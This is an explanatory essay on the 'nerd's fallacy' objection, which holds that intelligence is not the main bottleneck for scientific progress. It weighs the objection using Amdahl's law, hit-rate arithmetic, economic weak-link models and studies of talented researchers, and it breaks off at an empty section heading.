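# Is intelligence the bottleneck for scientific and technological progress? The "nerd's fallacy" objection and the evidence from drug development and engineering

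## What does the objection say, and who makes it?

Many forecasts about advanced AI assume that science and technology advance because people think. They infer that progress will speed up in proportion once AI systems think better and faster than people, and in far greater numbers, which they expect soon. The forecasts that rely most on this inference concern superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The "nerd's fallacy" objection is that the inference leaves out most of what research needs. Experiments take time, materials and money run short, and researchers need permission, so even a faster thinker has to wait. The objection gets its name from its explanation of the error, which is that people who live by their intelligence overrate it.

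Some people do hold the view that the objection attacks. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls it the "superintelligence perspective". On this view, AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. This feedback loop, often called an intelligence explosion, will soon produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans. The world will then change very quickly, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes a similar assumption among the leading AI developers, who are racing to build self-improving models because they believe problems as hard as cancer need superintelligence.

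### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the objection in 2008 in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. He was answering believers in the Singularity, a hypothetical moment when self-improving machines advance technology beyond what people can foresee. He quotes one of their scenarios, in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, takes a few more hours to work out how artificial proteins fold, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, FedEx delivers a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building better nanotechnology. Kelly thought a machine that intelligent might well exist by 2045, but that not much would happen the day after it appeared.

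He thinks the scenario rests on confusing intelligence with work. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem will solve it.

He supports this with examples that belong to two different arguments, which he doesn't separate. The particle collider example shows that some questions can't be answered without new data. Physicists who want to know what happens to subatomic particles have to build an enormous machine and look. Without a collider, even physicists a thousand times smarter "will know nothing new". "Nothing" is too strong, since theorists do sometimes find new things in old data, but the point holds. The example of the cell's metabolism shows that some experiments take a fixed amount of time. An experiment on living tissue runs at the speed of the tissue, so results take days, months or years however quickly the experimenter thinks. The distinction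 matters because a second collider or a thousand more cell cultures would ease a shortage of data but wouldn't make a cell age any sooner.

Kelly restated the argument in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, in places almost word for word, and extended it. He wrote that simulation does not remove the wait, because a model can only run faster than the thing it models by leaving something out, and somebody then has to test it against reality, which can't be sped up. He also applied the argument to the intelligence explosion, because inventing a smarter AI takes experiments, data and trial and error, like any other research. In both essays he grants that a superhuman AI would speed science up, but he disputes that the results would arrive almost at once.

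Writers who took up the argument in 2025 and 2026 mostly differ over which missing input to put first. The Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, chooses industrial plant and quick feedback. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that Los Alamos, the laboratory where Oppenheimer, Feynman and Bohr worked on the atomic bomb, accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. The factories that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. This is good evidence that physicists alone could not have built a bomb, but weaker evidence about what held the project up, because a cheap input can also be the scarce one.

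Mukunda adds that intelligence helps most where answers come back fast and clear, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. His opening example, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, therefore fits his argument. Intelligence helps much less in cancer research, because living systems take years to respond. He allows that it might raise the share of tested ideas that work, but says it cannot remove the wait for results. This is a larger concession than he suggests, because someone who picks better ideas runs fewer failed experiments, which also take years.

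The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), gives most weight to material and political obstacles. An engineer at a leading AI firm had suggested that AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that everybody already knows what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear for their jobs, the finance minister has other priorities, and in some cities armed gangs profit from the shortage. Unlike Kelly, who is concerned with how people find things out, Fukuyama is largely concerned with whether anyone uses what people already know.

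Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about medical regulation, argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that the scarce inputs in medicine are permission and clinical trials. She also reports that someone who works at an AI lab told her at dinner that AI will soon be "hyperpersuasive", so intelligence will overcome political obstacles too. Teslo was unconvinced. But a determined defender of the inference has to make the same kind of claim, that each supposed limit on intelligence is one more problem that intelligence can solve.

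### Why "nerd's"

The label "nerd's fallacy" has no settled origin, but the charge itself is easier to find. Kelly remarked in 2017 that faith in thinking as a cure-all is common among "guys who like to think". In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, an undated post on the same blog, he argues that clever people credit their own success to intelligence and conclude that more intelligence must bring more success in everything. The essayist Venkatesh Rao is ruder in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, where he sees a kind of narcissism in the smartest people worrying about superintelligence.

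The economics writer Noah Smith suggests in a footnote to a 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion, that many intelligent people tacitly assume that the quality that made them stand out among their peers is "the fundamental stuff of the Universe". He thinks this helps explain why so many people in the technology industry consider it almost heresy to call intelligence one factor of production among many.

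Clever people may believe in the power of intelligence because the belief flatters them, but it could still be true. Someone who has spent a career on trials or regulation has a similar motive to find that those matter most. But if clever people would believe in the power of intelligence whether or not it was real, an outsider can learn very little from how many of them believe in it, and has to look at the arguments and the record.

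It also describes some believers poorly. The head of an AI company, for example, wrote one of the more careful lists of what intelligence cannot do.

### Planes and pilots

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes to treat intelligence as economists treat labour, land or capital. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Suppose it has sixty pilots and a hundred planes, and each plane takes one pilot. Pilots are the bottleneck, or binding constraint. This is the input whose increase would help most, while more of the other input adds little. Each new pilot puts another plane in the air until there are a hundred pilots. After that, planes are the bottleneck. The marginal return to pilots is what one more pilot adds while the number of planes stays fixed, so it falls from one extra plane in the air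 to almost nothing.

The marginal return to intelligence, likewise, is how much more progress results from one more unit of thinking ability or thinking time, with everything else held fixed. Amodei asks, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Economists have taken up the question, and Benjamin Jones opens a 2026 paper on AI with the passage. The answer can differ between fields, and it can change within a field when the supply of other inputs changes, just as the return to pilots changes when an air force buys more planes.

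Amodei offers a guess at five things that limit intelligence or have to accompany it:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
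- Constraints from humans. These include the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, and he thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has kept their effect small.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer must spend a minimum of energy on each bit that it erases.

Amodei includes both of Kelly's examples, the collider and the cell, so the two largely agree about what the limits are. They differ more about how long the limits last. Amodei expects the other inputs to hold intelligence back heavily at first, then less as intelligence is used to work around them, though he expects physical law to remain a limit. A laboratory that needs live animals today may find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Better engineering may get the next accelerator built sooner,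 and reformers may redesign the clinical trial system. Kelly says much less about this possibility. In his example, the physicists become a thousand times smarter and the number of colliders stays the same.

Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Amodei uses the word for a general problem-solving ability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. Kelly, in the post on the thinkism fallacy, means something closer to IQ, and lists creativity, imagination, intuition and perseverance among the other things needed to solve a problem. A machine that was intelligent in Amodei's sense would therefore already have much of what Kelly says is missing. Kelly's remaining objection is mainly that progress also requires data, practical experience and time. Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, makes the more basic complaint that nobody has justified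 the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts at all. He may be right, but the dispute about bottlenecks doesn't depend on measuring intelligence, because one can still ask how much faster a laboratory would work with a thousand more excellent researchers and no more equipment.

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, by the engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2025), sorts the causes of delay in research into five kinds. It separates "deep intelligence", the flash of insight that suggests a new catalyst, from routine labour such as cleaning data. Duraisamy thinks that insight is not the main bottleneck in many problems. However, AI can also take over much of the routine labour, so it can sometimes ease bottlenecks other than insight.

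### Three claims under one name

People who raise the objection may be making any of three claims. The weak claim is that intelligence alone is not enough for progress. The middle claim is that other inputs limit how much progress can speed up, however much intelligence becomes available. The strong claim is that more intelligence would add little.

Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim, which rules out the FedEx scenario and any other in which the world is transformed within days. Amodei accepts it as readily as Kelly does, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

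The strong claim has few committed defenders. Amodei says that Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias, two writers on economics and policy, have raised it as a serious concern, though he doubts that they fully hold it. Smith's essay quotes some people who come closer to holding it. The AI researcher François Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly a sphere, and suggests that smart humans may be near that point. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many real-world tasks, such as forecasting elections, trained people are already close to the limit that chance imposes. But these arguments are about how well a single mind can perform, and they don't address what a great many minds could do. Smith takes the idea of a ceiling seriously but still expects large gains, because people can make as many copies of an AI system as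 they can build computers for, and because it can find patterns in more data than any human could hold in mind. By October 2026, the man who had described the nerd's fallacy was predicting, in *A golden age of science is coming*, that AI would revive scientific progress.

Amodei rejects the strong claim outright because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very capable people would drastically speed up progress, particularly if they could direct experiments as well as analyse the results. He rejects the opposite extreme, an instant Singularity, just as firmly, and expects the truth to be a messy mixture of the two that varies by field.

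Most of the critics seem to mean the middle claim, although their wording often strays from it. Fukuyama writes that the "binding constraint" on economic growth is not a lack of intelligence. Taken strictly, this means that more intelligence would add little, but he ends the essay by allowing that AI may bring huge productivity gains. Teslo's title has the same ambiguity, and her argument is about medicine, where she expects trials and regulation to hold progress back more than ever as AI improves. Kelly also makes the middle claim when he remarks that the world will often set the pace of a machine's innovations. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their arguments show at most that the superintelligence perspective is wrong about speed and scale, and that the strongest of them are not arguments against its direction.

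Amodei could agree with the middle claim. He writes that a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten, but he forecasts fifty to a hundred years of biological progress in five to ten. Kelly hopes for a significant acceleration but expects no instant discoveries, even in the first year after a smarter-than-human AI appears. A cap on the speed-up could let research go ten times faster or only 10 percent faster, so agreeing that there is a cap settles very little until somebody says how high it is.

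## How much faster can discovery go if only the thinking speeds up?

A first estimate of the cap comes from computer engineering. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can use them, and the other parts take as long as before. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl inspired, gives the overall gain, and it fits a research project equally well. Suppose that a fraction f of the project's time goes on thinking, that thinking becomes s times faster, and that nothing else changes. Then:

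speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A ten-year project with f = 0.3 has three years of thinking and seven of everything else, such as building equipment, running tests and waiting for approval. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes 7.3 years, a speed-up of 1.37. If thinking becomes instant, the project still takes seven years, so the speed-up is limited to 1.43. With f = 0.9, the limit is 10, and thinking ten times faster achieves only about half of that, so even faster thinking would still help considerably.

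Duraisamy applies the law to whole fields. He guesses that AI could take on perhaps 90% of the work that limits progress in pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which would allow a 1.4-fold speed-up, because people still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests, persuade regulators and retrain pilots. His shares include routine labour and some of the testing as well as thinking, so they overstate how much faster thinking alone could speed up each field.

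For mathematics, though, even 90% may be too low. If a computer both proposes answers and checks them, the checking speeds up too, so f approaches 1 and the limit almost disappears. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives an example from the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest possible network when each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps of each other. A public table tracks the records for 126 versions of the problem, and its log lists 192 new records across 80 of them between January and 7 October 2026. The log is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused the burst, but the burst came as AI systems for this kind of search arrived.

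The law also assumes that thinking and testing happen one after the other. They often overlap, as when a biologist plans the next study while the mice in the current one age. Removing thinking time during a test saves nothing, so in such cases the law overstates the gain. But a much larger fault makes it understate the gain.

### Choosing better experiments

Amdahl's law takes the list of experiments as fixed, and a better thinker would run different ones. Most new ideas fail when somebody tests them, and a discovery has to pay for the failures that came before it. The hit rate is the share of tested ideas that turn out to work. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, a success takes 1/(hit rate) attempts on average, so:

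expected time per success = (thinking time + testing time) / hit rate

Suppose an idea takes one year of thinking and four of testing, and one idea in ten works. Each success then takes an average of 50 project-years. These numbers are invented, though one in ten is close to the success rate of drug candidates that reach human trials. Instant thinking would reduce the average to 40 project-years, a speed-up of 1.25, as Amdahl's law gives for f = 0.2. If better thinking also raised the success rate to 30%, the average would fall to about 13 project-years, a speed-up of 3.75 over the original 50.

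Most of that gain comes from choosing better ideas. With the higher hit rate and no time saved on thinking, a success takes about 17 project-years. Even if the better thinkers spent twice as long on each idea, a success would take only 20. So a person who correctly believes that faster thinking hardly helps can still badly underrate intelligence.

Better choices also have a limit, because even with instant thinking and a perfect hit rate, the success still needs four years of testing. That caps the speed-up at 12.5 times. The cap is higher where hits are rarer, so good judgement can help far more in a field where one idea in a thousand works than in one where half do. Better thinking can also shorten the tests. If researchers learned to spot a failure after one year instead of four, nine failures and a success would take 13 years of testing, about the same as if the hit rate had tripled.

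Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay from the time of GPT-4, describes the same two possibilities for AI research. It leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times as productive as people or a thousand times. Three is plausible if each breakthrough has to wait for a lot of straightforward work to supply the information, and a thousand is plausible if people routinely miss breakthroughs that the existing data would already support. The formula suggests that a factor of a thousand requires either that hits are extremely rare today or that the better thinker can skip most of the testing.

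How much better thinking can raise the hit rate depends on why ideas fail. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, describes innovation as a search over questions, ideas, designs and tests. In drug discovery, the search includes choosing a disease target and a mechanism to use against it. He thinks AI is currently best at generating designs, but a perfect molecule aimed at the wrong target still fails. Suppose one target in five is right, and half the molecules aimed at a right target work. The hit rate is then 10%, and perfect molecular design would raise it only to 20%.

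DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects choosing among hypotheses to become one of the main difficulties once AI can produce them by the million. He accepts, up to a point, that choosing is also reasoning and should get easier too, but reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. He also warns that every project in a programme can look plausible while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption. The formula's attempts are then no longer independent, so ten projects that share a fatal assumption amount to one attempt, and adding a hundred more like them would not help.

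### Tests at the same time and tests in sequence

Fifty project-years can mean one team working for fifty years or ten teams working for five. Running the projects in parallel costs the same and removes most of the wait, though it does not guarantee a result. Ten projects with a 10% hit rate have a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as three projects with a 30% hit rate. So if a company can already afford to test everything at once, choosing projects better mainly saves it money, and it still waits four or five years for the results.

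A laboratory on a fixed budget can spend the savings on more projects. If it always has fifty under way, it gets one success a year with the original numbers and 3.75 with instant thinking and the higher hit rate, though each success still takes four years from idea to result. Whether research has sped up therefore depends on whether we measure discoveries per year or the wait for a particular discovery, which matters more to a patient with a particular disease.

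Money can't shorten the wait when each experiment depends on the result of the one before (serial dependence). Five such experiments of four years each take twenty years, however many laboratories are available. Second Thoughts describes a scenario in which a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein work on one project, and predicts diminishing returns because the copies would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

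Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting for each result by running every possible next experiment at once. If each experiment has two possible results, and researchers know in advance what to try after each, a chain of five becomes 31 simultaneous experiments that finish in four years. A chain of ten becomes 1,023. This fails if nobody can list the possible results beforehand, or if a later experiment needs something that an earlier one makes, such as a new strain of mice. Thinking may be more useful for planning fewer, more informative rounds. Cutting five rounds to three would shorten the work from twenty years to twelve.

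### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that more thinking can't reduce the amount of testing needed. Economists instead leave open how far one input can replace another. Their production functions, which are formulas for the output that a given set of inputs yields, include a number called the elasticity of substitution that measures how easily this replacement happens. If the elasticity is below 1, scarce testing limits output however plentiful thinking becomes, while at 1 or above there is no such limit.

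In the usual version the elasticity, σ, stays constant. Call the cognitive labour in a field C and its experiments E, set both to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight:

output = (½Cʳ + ½Eʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 0.5, r is −1, and output is 1/(½/C + ½/E), which starts at 1. When only C grows, this is Amdahl's law with f = 0.5. Doubling cognitive labour raises output to 1.33, and ten times as much raises it to 1.82. With unlimited cognitive labour, the term ½/C falls to zero and output reaches 2, so faster thinking can at most double the rate of discovery.

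For other cases there is a general formula in work by two Stanford economists, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If an input accounts for a share k of costs, an unlimited supply of it multiplies output by (1/(1−k)) raised to the power σ/(1−σ). Applied to thinking in research, it gives these limits:

| Elasticity of substitution | Thinking is 30% of costs | 50% of costs | 90% of costs |
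|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

If thinking is half the cost of research, unlimited intelligence could make research a third faster or eight times as fast, depending on how far the elasticity is below 1.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones use a function of this kind to study how AI would affect growth. They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries that improve quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Slow industries come to dominate, and growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They apply the same reasoning to research. With an elasticity below 1, a one-time automation of some research tasks gives a temporary boost, in their standard case,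 but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year raises the growth rate permanently, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Growth explodes only if machines take over every task. With an elasticity of exactly 1, growth can explode before machines take over every task. Above 1, ordinary investment in machines would be enough to cause an explosion without any AI, which is one reason Aghion and colleagues think a value below 1 is the natural assumption.

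One of the three, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, later applied the approach to single fields of research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he imagines a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Roughly two-thirds of research spending goes to people and one-third to machines. With an elasticity of 0.5, making machines infinitely productive at all the tasks they already do would make progress 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives only 1.5 for a one-third share, but the laboratory also stops paying for those tasks, and spending that money on the others speeds progress by another factor of 1.5. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the rest still need microscopes, centrifuges and buildings, progress is 1.44 times as fast.

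The gain is much larger if machines also take over work that people do now. If they take over a quarter of it, the speed-up is at most fourfold. If they take over 90%, the limit is 225-fold, though this assumes that every machine in the laboratory, including equipment such as centrifuges, becomes infinitely productive. For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over more than about half of the human tasks, however well it does them. If it takes over 60%, the machines must become about a hundred times more productive to reach that speed-up, and if it takes over 80%, about ten times. On these assumptions, how many kinds of research work AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

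### How good is the evidence for weak links?

Much depends on the elasticity of 0.5, which Benjamin Jones takes from a study he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019. The study estimated the elasticity separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found that it was below 1 in all of them and about 0.5 in the median field. But the study compared teams of different people, so it measured how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. Thinking may not make up for a missing experiment to the same degree.

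Computers have sped up far more than the work people do with them. Charles Jones reckons that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) makes the same point about the whole economy, since a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computers are everywhere. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern.

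This is strong evidence about arithmetic but weaker evidence about intelligence, because a person with a faster calculator still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Charles Jones calls these decisions the remaining weak links. An AI system that made them well would relieve the bottleneck that kept faster arithmetic from having a larger effect.

In Benjamin Jones's framework, choosing an experiment is one more task, so doing it perfectly can't make up for a shortage of experiments. Jones acknowledges that he includes creative search only in a simple way. Suppose instead that better choices triple the hit rate, as in the earlier example, so that each experiment is worth three of the old ones. In the equal-weights case with an elasticity of 0.5, E rises from 1 to 3, and the limit rises from 2 to 6. Economists who measured only how easily thinking substitutes for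 testing would miss this increase.

Weak-link models give low estimates for the economy as a whole. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. They treat cognitive labour as a third of GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by 18% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, 50% at 0.5, and more than 200% at 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from the published version of Charles Jones's essay, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2.

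These calculations assume a fixed list of tasks that machines can do. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation yields new ideas and the ideas yield more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and the model's income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. Jones and Tonetti call these numbers preliminary. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and they describe this measurement as "heroic".

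Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between the two groups. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, is a good example of the optimists' reply. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as people by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040 as a result. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is a fair reply to a model in which people are the only weak link. It helps less with experiments on living tissue, because cell cultures grow no faster when a robot tends them all night. Bayesian Investor accepts that other weak links, such as energy, will remain.

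### Why the answer changes with time

An elasticity depends on the length of time considered. A laboratory that gains a thousand brilliant researchers this month still has the same microscopes, so at first the newcomers can only analyse old data better and choose the next tests more carefully. In ten years they may have invented a better microscope, or a blood test that replaces a long wait for symptoms, and intelligence can then replace far more of the testing. Jones and Tonetti note the same effect in the wider economy, where machines can replace labour more easily once firms have had time to change which tasks they automate.

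The ten-year project described earlier has three years of thinking and seven of everything else, so instant thinking cuts it to seven years. If the researchers also invent a method that cuts those seven years to two, the project goes five times faster, well above the "limit" of 1.43. Amdahl's law still holds, but the seven years are no longer fixed. Duraisamy qualifies his own figures by allowing that intelligence may at some threshold create tools that remove physical bottlenecks. This possibility is also the main reason Amodei expects the other inputs to matter less over time.

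Developing a new method runs into the same delays, though, because its inventors must build it, test it and show that it agrees with the old one. The opportunities also differ between fields. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where researchers can standardise their specimens, procedures and instruments, and less where they depend on large facilities, fieldwork or observations that nobody can repeat.

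A second long-run effect works against acceleration. Benjamin Jones points out that if advances get harder as a field progresses, a burst of AI ability speeds up progress more at first than later. The long-run gain could therefore be larger or smaller than the short-run one, depending on whether new methods arrive faster than the problems get harder.

### What somebody would have to measure

Benjamin Jones proposes measuring three things in each field: the share of research tasks that AI can do, its cost advantage over people at those tasks, and the elasticity. Developers' tests of AI systems could provide some of these measurements if they covered whole research projects. His example is PaperBench, which breaks the replication of twenty machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded steps. But the usual average of the scores would be misleading, because a system that gets 90% of the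 steps right may complete no projects if the other 10% are essential. To estimate the elasticity, experimenters could vary how much help a team gets with some of the steps and measure the effect on the finished result.

His three measurements leave out several quantities on which the examples above turned:

- The hit rate, and how much it rises when better thinkers choose what to test.
- The number of experiments that have to follow one another, and the shortest time that each can take.
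- The rate at which new instruments and methods shorten the testing itself.

The hit rate is probably the most important of these for the dispute, since critics and enthusiasts can agree about every delay in a laboratory and still disagree about how many of its experiments were worth running. A fair test would give similar laboratories the same equipment and budget, let AI choose the experiments in half of them, and compare their successes. This might take weeks in mathematics or software, but it would take at least four years in a field where each experiment takes that long.

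## Do more capable researchers make more discoveries?

If better judgement raises the hit rate, people who think better should discover more, even among scientists with similar training. Psychologists and economists have tested this by following very able young people for decades.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in 1971, tracks people who took the SAT, a university entrance test, by the age of 13 and scored in roughly the top 1% for their age. In 2008 the psychologists Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 of them, more than 25 years after the test. At every degree level, those with higher maths scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This counts against the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold. However, high scorers may also have had better supervisors or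 better-funded laboratories than others with the same degree.

Scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six problems worth seven points each, allow finer comparisons. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Agarwal and Gaule traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications in mathematics, 4.3% more citations and a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate. A gap of 11 points, or one standard deviation, was therefore associated with about a third more publications and about 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictor of later achievement.

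The differences were greatest for the rarest achievements. Among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields medal, the subject's most famous prize, as graduates of the ten top-ranked departments. That figure is imprecise, because only about nine of the 4,710 participants won a Fields medal. *Finding Young Einsteins*, by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, also concludes that Olympiads are a good early sign of scientific talent, although it opens with Einstein, whose school performance did not reveal his talent and who left school without a diploma.

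If greater intelligence leads to more discoveries in any field, it should do so in mathematics, because mathematicians need hardly any equipment and don't have to wait for cell cultures to grow.

### Talent without opportunity

Even in mathematics, research output depends on more than ability. Olympiad participants from low-income countries published 34% less than participants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. Each additional point on the 42-point test is associated with 2.6% more publications, so the publication gap is about as large as a difference of 13 points. Agarwal and Gaule can't tell how much of this comes from weaker universities, the need to earn money or different interests.

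Bell, Chetty and colleagues' *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million American inventors, and used maths scores from New York City's public schools. Scores in third grade, at about age eight, strongly predicted who would later apply for a patent. But among the top 5% of scorers, children from the richest fifth of families in the sample were more than twice as likely to become inventors as the others. Differences in third-grade scores accounted for only 31% of the gap in invention between richer and poorer children. Differences in eighth-grade scores accounted for 48%, perhaps because poorer children had fallen behind by then. According to a summary by the research group Opportunity Insights, poorer children in the top 5% were no more likely to become inventors than affluent children with below-average scores.

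Contact with inventors explains part of the difference. Children who moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors if they moved young. Where people grew up also influenced what they invented. Among people living in Boston, those from Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent in medical devices. Inborn talent seems unlikely to explain this pattern. Bell and colleagues estimate that moving a child from an area like New Orleans to one like Austin would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37%.

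Talent therefore makes more difference when combined with exposure, just as the pilots in Amodei's air force need planes. The chance of becoming an inventor rose steeply with maths scores in richer families, but much less in poorer ones.

Studies in Finland, a much more equal country, linked inventing to both ability and family background. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), by Philippe Aghion and three co-authors, used the intelligence tests that Finnish men take when they enter the army. Men with higher scores were more likely to invent, even compared with their own brothers. Agarwal and Gaule describe the correlation between inventing and visuospatial ability (skill at reasoning about shapes) as significant but relatively weak. A weak correlation can still accompany a large difference in odds because inventing is so rare. Even among American children from the richest 1% of families,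 Bell and colleagues found that only 8 in 1,000 became inventors.

The same four economists studied Finland again in *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023), using data on 1.45 million people. They found that parents' education explained much of the link between family income and invention. Parents' education mattered much less after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the early 1970s.

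### Losing scientists and losing buildings

Able scientists usually get better laboratories too, so comparing individuals can't show how much ability adds when the equipment is the same. That would require changing the people and the equipment separately, and events in Germany came close to doing this. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from the universities, and in the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost many buildings, for reasons that had little to do with how their research was going.

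In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared how losing scientists and losing physical capital affected the research output of science departments. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Losing star scientists did far more damage than losing others, because stars attract other successful scientists.

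Waldinger's comparison is the most direct evidence that people mattered more than equipment, and a critic who says that laboratories are always the bottleneck has to explain it. But it is also consistent with the critics' middle claim, that other inputs cap the speed-up. In Amodei's air force example, losing a pilot grounds a plane and losing a spare plane changes nothing, but a thousand extra pilots would soon run out of planes. Similarly, Waldinger's comparison suggests that scientists were scarcer than equipment in those departments, but it doesn't show how much adding many more scientists would have raised output.

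There are other reasons for caution. Part of the lasting difference arose because a university with enough money can rebuild a bombed laboratory, while a scientist who has fled may never come back. When a scientist was dismissed, the department lost experience, reputation and labour as well as intelligence. Many of those scientists continued their work abroad, so science as a whole lost less than their departments did. Research in the 1930s also relied far less on expensive machines than particle physics does now.

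The war in Ukraine is a more recent but less informative comparison, because it has removed people and equipment together. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, report that Ukrainian scientists' output of papers fell by about 10% after the Russian invasion. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and 22% of the top universities had suffered physical destruction. These totals are not enough to determine how much of the fall each loss caused.

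### Where the émigrés went

*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, examines how the arrival of talented chemists affected invention. It compares the research fields of chemists who left Germany for the United States with the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

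Most of the 31% increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields. Inventors already working there did not become more productive. Without the émigrés, some of the newcomers would presumably have invented something else. The increase is therefore good evidence that a few outstanding people can redirect research, but weaker evidence that they raise the total amount of invention.

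After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated, and some took posts in the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians who worked on similar problems then published less, and more of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' own work made up for this loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

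The limited number of salaried posts at American universities may explain this result. Otherwise it looks like a serious problem for anyone who expects more talent to bring more discoveries, since mathematicians don't need equipment such as colliders. Agarwal and Gaule mention the same limit on posts when they warn that developing talent in poorer countries could displace mathematicians elsewhere. They still favour doing it, arguing that the most talented people are disproportionately likely to make breakthroughs. A count of papers could miss such a gain if a department produces the same number of papers but a few of them are much better.

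### Repeat discoverers and late discoveries

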